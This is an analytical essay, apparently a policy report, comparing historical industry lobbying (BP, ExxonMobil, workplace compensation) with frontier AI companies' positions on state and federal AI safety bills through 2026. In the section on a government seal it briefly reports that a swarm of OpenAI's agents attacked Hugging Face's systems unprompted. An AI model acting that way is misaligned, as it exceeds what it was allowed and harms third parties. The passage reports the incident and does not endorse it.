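The Senate abandoned climate legislation in July 2010, and for years afterward there was no serious prospect of a national carbon price. BP and Shell kept asking for one. In 2015 they and four other European companies called on governments to price carbon. In 2017 they and ExxonMobil backed a plan for a federal tax starting at $40 a ton. In return, the government would scrap the EPA's carbon rules and, in the original version, protect companies from climate lawsuits.

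Washington State then offered a better test, because its voters might actually impose a price. A ballot measure in November 2018 proposed a fee of $15 a ton, which would have added about 13 cents to a gallon of gasoline, compared with about 36 cents under the federal plan. The measure failed. BP, which owned the state's largest refinery, spent around $13 million to defeat it, more than any other company, and said that it exempted too many other polluters. Shell also had a refinery in the state but gave no money to the campaign against the measure.

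BP has also supported a carbon price that became law. In 2020 it quit three trade groups over disagreements about climate policy, including the regional oil association that had organized the 2018 campaign. In 2021 it supported a Washington law that created a permit market. Refineries got free permits at first, but fuel suppliers had to obtain permits for what they sold, so the law cost BP money.

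BP's record fits a lasting preference for one kind of carbon price, which covers its competitors, replaces other rules and protects its refineries. Its 2007 statement would have been a poor guide to its position in 2018 if read as support for carbon pricing in general, or in 2021 if dismissed as tactical. The tactical explanation fits ConocoPhillips better. There is more direct evidence that ExxonMobil's support was tactical. In 2021, Greenpeace journalists posing as recruiters secretly recorded one of its lobbyists saying that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive replied that these comments did not represent the company's position.

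### How AI companies influence policy

These tests rely on a company leaving a record. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry tries to influence American regulation. The table shows the channels the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
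| Advocacy | lobbying and similar direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | officials deferring to people with prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | influencing news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that the industry's influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals at the expense of others.

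Seventeen interviews can identify channels but can't measure how well each one works. The counts show only how many experts raised a channel, and a different group might have given different answers. The study also relies on experts' beliefs about companies' efforts and doesn't trace any of these efforts to a change in a particular law.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to federal agencies about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if they were overwhelming regulators with technical material. The paper found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. This doesn't conflict with the interviews, because agenda-setting happens mostly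 before an agency asks for comments. An AI company's formal submissions may therefore be a poor guide to its influence.

### Does the motive matter?

A company's motives are often mixed. Browne may have believed in a carbon price while BP's refinery managers wanted free permits and its lobbyists wanted to avoid EPA regulation, and all of them helped decide what BP did. Knowing which motive was strongest helps predict whether a company will defend a rule later, but it may be irrelevant to judging the rule itself.

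Employers had a selfish reason to support laws on workplace injuries. In a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers, 95 percent of respondents favored automatic compensation for accidents, largely because lawsuits by injured workers were expensive and unpredictable. The laws that followed also let workers collect compensation without proving that their employer was at fault.

A law can also survive without lasting support from industry. Most employers opposed Social Security in 1935, and after the Second World War the US Chamber of Commerce tried to replace the program's pensions with a basic minimum benefit. The Eisenhower administration wasn't interested. Folsom recalled that by then an attack on the program would have met "a terrific amount of opposition" from the public.

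## Which binding rules have frontier AI companies backed, and which have they opposed?

OpenAI called in 2023 for the government to license the most powerful AI models. Most laws and bills since then have been less strict, requiring developers to publish their safety practices, report dangerous incidents or hire independent evaluators. Only a few would let a government stop a model.

The companies publish their plans for national laws but often negotiate over state bills in private. The fullest account of such negotiations is a December 7, 2026 post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the post in detail. Amodei has a stake in how people see this history, though some of what he disclosed embarrassed his company.

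### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Amodei says he expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, because all of them disliked this bill far more than most legislation. He sketched several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with its sponsor. Anthropic's lawyers turned one into formal text, and Amodei wrote most of the letter that asked the legislature for amendments. He also phoned the governor to repeat the company's position. His account of the other companies' views comes from a competitor and doesn't show what each of them asked for.

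### Disclosure laws, then audits

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says that the company supported the recent state laws of this kind, but that transparency alone is no longer enough.

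Illinois went further with SB 315, which IAPP's *A view from DC* distinguishes from the California and New York laws by its independent third-party audits. Amodei calls it the strongest law in the country and believes Anthropic played a key part in passing it. He says that after SB 53 became law, the company also pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

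OpenAI published its own plan in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write the content of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into national law and then preempt the states. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. The plan shows that OpenAI was by then willing to accept the duties in all three state laws, provided they became the only ones, but not whether it had wanted any of the three when they were still state bills.

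The two companies disagreed more openly in Massachusetts. A proposal in the state senate would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models pose catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic pushed for a stronger law, so Google and OpenAI presumably opposed the proposal or wanted it weakened.

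### Attempts to block state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from passing AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the freeze and asked for a national transparency standard. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing safety policies and giving outside researchers access to their models even though no federal law required it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill that contained it.

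The next serious attempt to preempt state AI laws offered something in exchange. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support such a bill. According to LawAI, a legal research group, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On June 4, 2026, they published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws.

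In return, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Before releasing a model, they would have to disclose which risks they had assessed and what they had done about them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, which is 6 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.06 percent for one that earns $50 billion.

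Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one with duties of this kind on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Like OpenAI's plan, the draft combined national duties with preemption of state law. Anthropic set a stricter condition for preemption. In its June framework, it said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the national law was at least as strong as the framework itself. Neither company's plan is an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act.

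### What the companies proposed for themselves

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei all published plans for regulating frontier AI within five weeks in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify that developers met them and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They differed over how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release.

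The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover a developer only if it builds models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If two companies trained equally powerful models above that computing threshold, one that earns $200 million and spends $1.5 billion on research would be covered, while one that earns $400 million and spends $900 million would not, even though its model may be just as dangerous. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may come to need less computing, and that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense.

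Covered developers would have to publish a risk report on their models every six months and report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, saying whether it agreed with the developer's main conclusions. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggests that the industry could pay for evaluations through a common fund.

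The framework is less definite about blocking a model's release. It calls for some way to block or deter dangerous releases, but leaves legislators to choose among several options. An agency might act when a developer had skipped a required evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little access. It might also act when the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Some options would limit the agency, for example by requiring it to sue or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

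The framework rules out a compliance defense, so a company that obeys the national rules would get no immunity from state lawsuits and no presumption in its favor.

In an essay published with the framework, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic intended to give "substantial financial backing" to its proposals on model testing and job losses.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft in Congress, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

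Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

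The Commerce Department could not issue the order. It would have to petition a federal court and prove the danger with its own evidence, separate from an evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

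Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

Anthropic's draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would leave in place ordinary state liability law and state laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers. The original FRONTIER Act preempted much the same laws. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

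The draft differed from Anthropic's own framework of four months earlier in several ways.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | government sets standards and explores licensing | evaluators certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | an agency, directly or through a court | a court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Grounds for stopping it | missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | foreseeable and imminent risk above the harm threshold |
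| State laws | stay unless the national law is at least as strong as the framework | displaced on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | agency reviews who is covered every year and may write rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

The framework had listed court enforcement among its options, so the court's role was not a reversal. Pairing weak evaluation with preemption is harder to reconcile with the framework, because by Anthropic's own test, a law with self-certified evaluators was too weak to justify displacing state laws.

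### The critics' case

Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." A ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because a company could still decline to rehire a strict evaluator.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry." He noticed that it instructed the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. This omission could matter in a close case, even though the judge would hear about the danger anyway because the Commerce Department would have to prove it. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would take that power away from state courts. This is an advocate's reading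 of an untested text, though the clause about state courts supports it.

Hashim objected that the draft was too rigid. If the Commerce Department could never tighten the standards and states could no longer legislate, Congress would have to pass a new law to respond to more dangerous models. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI, said that a law that preempts state safety rules should at least create national rules that can evolve.

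Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. He credited it with good provisions on companies' security and with addressing models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research. But he judged it much weaker than the Act overall.

### What Anthropic said in reply

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft bill as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days, Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, gave a longer answer. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints much of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

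Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped would become law. His firmest promise was that the company would rewrite the preemption section, whose wording was "not precise enough," to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a developer can shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not constrain regulation by either the states or the federal government.

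Cimino promised less about blocking models. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used," but said that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is open to abuse. He compared the procedure to the government's existing emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that, in a workplace emergency, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the company. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He noted that it had already done this informally to Anthropic's Fable 5, with bad results.

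Cimino said that the harm threshold came directly from California law and did not excuse companies from liability for smaller harms. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold but did not propose a new figure. However, SB 53 uses a similar definition of catastrophic risk mostly to determine what a developer must plan for and report, whereas the threshold in Anthropic's draft would determine when the government could act.

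Bullock later wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always said sensible things about AI safety laws, but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei responded in a December post that the text was an attempt to put the framework into legislative language for some congressional offices, and not even a first draft of a complete bill. He said that the team had packaged the text so that it looked complete and that the preemption clause was too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he thought the team had gone beyond its task.

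Amodei also admitted that he had never read the text. He said it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that he would have read every word of a real bill twice, as he had with SB 1047. This fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on the draft's policies.

### Bills before Congress at the end of 2026

Anthropic may also have had a part in delaying a Senate bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, about what may be the same bill. According to Punchbowl's unnamed sources, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report's headline does not include the reason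 for the disagreements, so Anthropic may have thought the bill was too strong, too weak or badly drafted.

By early December, there were three other proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three.

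*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

| | Who evaluates models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | independent organizations | evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
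| MONITOR Act | independent organizations | government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government staff inside the companies | government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

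The companies' published plans suggest where they might object. In June, OpenAI asked for a national law that preempts state laws, but none of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. Anthropic's framework allows for government testers one day replacing independent evaluators, and its position on liability is compatible with the SAFE AI draft. But one of the framework's safeguards would forbid an agency to block a model based on the agency's own assessment of the risk, which the SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary do. A published plan is a poor substitute for a position on a bill, as Anthropic's October draft showed.

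While Congress considered these bills, the Trump administration was already asking for some of the same things. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as effectively formalizing the administration's existing approach to releases. A White House task force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Public warnings and campaign money

Companies have also made general statements that do not commit them to any bill. In September 2026, *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were raising alarms about the safety of advanced AI. Amodei had published an essay arguing that developers must pace their progress. In October, Cimino said these ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law, and the leaked draft left them out. In early December, Altman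 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future."

Campaign money is a more costly signal, and AI companies and investors have spent it on both sides. Amodei says that in 2025 and 2026 Anthropic worked against what he calls the anti-regulation coalition, and that it helped pay for a counterweight to Leading the Future, a campaign fund on the other side. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what was spent on the 2026 midterms. Amodei has said he will personally lobby for AI laws in the states and in Washington in the coming months.

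### Positions by company

In the table, "not established" means that none of the sources named above records a position, though the company may well have taken one. The last row covers the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and two bills on developers' liability, the federal RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444. All the companies develop AI models except Andreessen Horowitz, which is an investment firm.

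| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | not established | sought amendments | not established | not established |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) | not established | opposed | not established | not established |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | proposed in 2026 to make them national and preempt the states | supported | not established | not established |
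| Illinois SB 315 | same proposal | supported | not established | not established |
| Massachusetts evaluation bill | at odds with Anthropic | supported a stronger state law | at odds with Anthropic | not established |
| Independent testing before release (plans of summer 2026) | supported | supported | supported | not established |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | not established | reported disagreements | not established | not established |
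| FRONTIER Act | not established | not established; circulated its own draft | not established | not established |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI draft | not established | not established | not established | not established |
| EU code of practice, RISE Act, Illinois SB 3444 | not established | not established | not established | not established |

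## How well do the historical patterns explain the AI companies' positions?

When Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to test frontier models and block dangerous ones, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Many incumbents have wanted rules for that reason, but incumbents have also wanted them to sell a substitute, limit lawsuits, escape state laws, reassure customers or burden foreign competitors, and each motive predicts something different about AI companies.

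### A safer product to sell

AI companies seem unlike DuPont in that none owns a safety method that a rule would make others buy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a strategy of publishing Anthropic's safety methods so that other companies can adopt them, and a published method earns little in license fees. The state laws and federal bills mostly require reports and outside evaluations, which nobody has patented. An audit requirement would give more work to evaluators, and METR, one of the best known, is a nonprofit.

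Anthropic's position looks more like that of the refrigerator makers, who defended limits on HFCs because they had already rebuilt their factories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. A firm loses little when the law requires what it already does, while its competitors have to catch up. But hosting a few evaluators costs far less than rebuilding a factory, so this advantage can't explain much of Anthropic's position.

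### Keeping competitors out

The record mostly doesn't fit the theory that AI companies want a barrier to entry, since such companies should favor rules with high fixed costs and no exemption for small firms. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's June framework has a similar threshold. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face the audits in the Obernolte–Trahan draft.

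Compliance would also add little to the existing barriers to entry. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* found that the cost of training, together with shortages of computing power, data and talent, pushes the market toward natural monopoly even without safety rules. Suppose a newcomer needs $2 billion to build and launch a frontier model, and reports and audits cost $20 million a year. The rule would then add 1 percent to its first-year costs, a much smaller increase than a small toy maker faced.

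However, exemptions can stop protecting smaller firms over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover many more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Revenue thresholds have a similar problem. A company that earns $60 million and triples its revenue every year will pass a $500 million threshold in two years, just as it becomes a serious competitor.

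The motive is most plausible for rules on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Ball notes that developers of these models often can't monitor how people use them, and can't guarantee that safeguards will last, because users can remove the safeguards with little computing power. A law that required monitoring or lasting safeguards would come close to banning open-weight releases, while companies that keep their weights private could comply at ordinary expense. In Kennard's terms, the difference in compliance costs would easily be large enough for the closed developers to profit.

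The open developers have lobbied too. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout California's SB 1047. Google had earlier asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, which now has such an exemption, with some exceptions. Yew and Judge suspect that companies exploit the vagueness of "open source", since Meta applies the term to its Llama models and others dispute this. No closed developer has been shown to have pushed for duties that open-weight developers could not meet. If one had, that would be the best evidence yet for the barrier theory.

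### Protection from lawsuits

The reactor companies accepted regulation but would not fuel large reactors without a liability shield. Ball has designed a similar bargain for AI. Developers could choose oversight by private bodies that the government authorizes, and certified developers would be protected from damages claims when customers misuse their models. This is a type of compliance defense, so victims would depend on the certifiers being strict. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing to be lenient.

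Anthropic has not asked for this bargain, and its June framework rejects a compliance defense. In spring 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI supported Illinois SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic opposed the bill. The liability motive therefore fits OpenAI but not Anthropic.

Insurers are behaving a little as they did before 1957. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let them exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability cover. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, so the developers' customers may start asking for a liability shield too.

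### One national law

This pattern fits OpenAI well. Like the chemical industry, it proposed a national law after several states had acted, and asked in return that states be barred from setting stricter rules. It also meets the test of accepting the strictest existing standard nationwide, because its June 2026 plan included the duties in Illinois's SB 315. But it disagreed with Anthropic over the stricter Massachusetts proposal, which suggests that it accepted the current rules partly to avoid tougher ones.

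The usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for AI than for refrigerators. A developer doesn't need a separate model for California to publish a safety framework there, and one good audit might satisfy several states. Complying with different state laws will cost fairly little unless the laws conflict or multiply. A federal ceiling would mainly protect developers from future state laws.

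Anthropic fits less well, because in 2025 it opposed a ten-year freeze that would have freed it from state AI laws altogether. But it then proposed, in its October draft, replacing the main state laws with weak federal duties. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended preemption by comparing it to the Atomic Energy Act, under which the national government regulates nuclear safety (Mowshowitz reprints his statement). The comparison helps the critics more than Anthropic, because the nuclear regulator can refuse a license, whereas the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a court under Anthropic's draft.

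### A government seal

Companies often ask for certification after they lose trust. The three AI companies published their plans for a body to certify developers in the summer of 2026, around the time of several alarming incidents. In the one Amodei considers most serious, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. This is sensible advice about safety, and it also applies to reputation, because the companies share one, which was also a problem for the meatpackers.

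The meatpackers had lost sales, though, and there is little sign that AI companies have. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A seal might still help AI companies win over voters or cautious buyers, such as hospitals and governments. The seal in Anthropic's October draft would have come from evaluators who certified themselves. As with canned meat in 1906, a seal like that is most useful to a careless company.

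### Chinese competitors

Shrimpers and tobacco companies asked the government to apply the rules they faced to foreign competitors. OpenAI did something similar in March 2025, when it urged the White House to consider bans on AI models made in China, citing security and privacy. It can't have been trying to equalize the cost of American safety laws, because no such laws covered frontier models yet.

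Anthropic wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls," the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. American shrimpers had to accept imports from boats that used turtle excluder devices, but a Chinese developer that adopted every safety practice in Anthropic's framework would still be unable to buy the best chips. The controls therefore hold back a competitor without extending a safety rule to it. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which would justify the controls even if Chinese models were perfectly safe. Commercial and security motives would both lead Anthropic to this position, so we can't infer from it which motive is stronger.

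Binding American rules would give the companies a more familiar complaint, that foreign competitors can avoid the rules. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and customers can download them even if no American auditor has examined their developers.

### Is safety advocacy a strategy for capture?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Both men had made their careers investing in technology companies, many of which would benefit from lighter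 rules, so their motives deserve the same scrutiny.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as Baptists. It cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. The poll shows that the moral argument has an audience, but it doesn't show that any company would profit from regulation, which the theory also requires. In a 2025 article on AI safety and regulatory capture, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued more generally, from theory and the record of other industries, that we should expect AI safety rules to be captured too. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't identify which rules would be captured or which companies would capture them.

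Critics with different politics accuse the companies of using safety to avoid binding rules. Yew and Judge argue that companies present evaluations, the tests developers run on their models, as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too new to write into law. In 2023 OpenAI told the government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent." A year later, responding to SB 1047, Amodei gave the same reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Companies also help pay for research on evaluations, which makes the voluntary system look more credible. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which had an incentive to give good ratings to the banks that paid them, but they do not claim that the tests are useless.

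*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, tried to measure the industry's influence. It drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles. The articles covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international summits, all events where industry influence was likely to be news. The count therefore shows that reporters have described a lot of such behavior, but it doesn't measure how much of it succeeded.

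Sacks's explanation and Yew and Judge's can't both be right about the same conduct. If Anthropic wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors, as Sacks claims, it should support strict, binding rules that reach small firms. If it wanted to avoid regulation, as Yew and Judge's explanation implies, it should offer voluntary commitments and resist mandates. Its caution over SB 1047 in 2024 and its October draft fit Yew and Judge's explanation better. Its support for state laws in 2025 and 2026 partly fits Sacks's, but those laws spare small firms.

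### How convincing are the replies?

Defenders of the companies point to the size thresholds in the current state laws. Most startups are far below them, so the thresholds are a good answer to the claim that these laws crush startups. They are a weaker answer to concerns about medium-sized companies that expect to grow, and they don't settle what happens to open-weight models.

Another reply is that the companies have backed rules that would cost them money. Frequent audits, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast models improve would all be expensive for Anthropic. But this reply is persuasive only if the rules would not cost Anthropic's competitors much more.

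The best evidence that Amodei and Clark didn't invent their worries about AI to win a market is that they voiced them early. In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei helped write a paper on AI's safety problems. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) called for new kinds of AI regulation. It came out that January, almost three years before ChatGPT, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI. He later helped found Anthropic. Neither man had a leading position in a large market to protect. But sincere people can still propose rules that suit them, and Amodei's early paper doesn't explain why his company's lobbyists circulated a bill with self-certified evaluators.

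### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Amodei went beyond audits and proposed that frontier companies slow, but not stop, the improvement of their models. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slower race can protect the leader. Reynolds made that complaint when Philip Morris backed a tobacco law limiting advertising and new products, and it opposed the law. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably to Amodei within a day. If slowing down helped only the leader, Anthropic's closest competitors should have objected.

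AI companies might all gain from safety regulation. Suppose two companies share a market worth $50 billion before development costs. Racing costs a company $20 billion, and developing more slowly costs $10 billion. If only one company races, it takes $40 billion of the market.

| | Competitor races | Competitor slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | earns $5 billion | earns $20 billion |
| Company slows down | earns nothing | earns $15 billion |

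Each company earns more by racing, whatever its competitor does, yet both would earn three times as much if they both slowed down as they would if they both raced. Each would therefore support a rule that binds them both, even if it would never slow down alone. Executives who fear a catastrophe and executives who just want to spend less would both support such a rule, so their agreement doesn't reveal their motive. This is also why antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to hold back with suspicion.

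On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the leaders' statements of September 12 were an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

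Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, and his essay asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. A court may find that four executives did not make an agreement by praising an idea in public.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for a rule that would raise their profits. So companies that want to slow down together have a legal reason to prefer a binding rule to a private agreement, whatever their other motives. Ball similarly says that it is safer for companies to share safety research through a government or private governance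 body than directly.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on the same bill

OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter that the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites as part of a fierce campaign by an industry that had claimed to want regulation. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The tests for tactical acceptance separate the two companies fairly well, though not on every point.

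OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, when no such law was close to passing. That timing counts in the company's favor, but a general request committed it to little. OpenAI later opposed the first major American bill that would have bound it.

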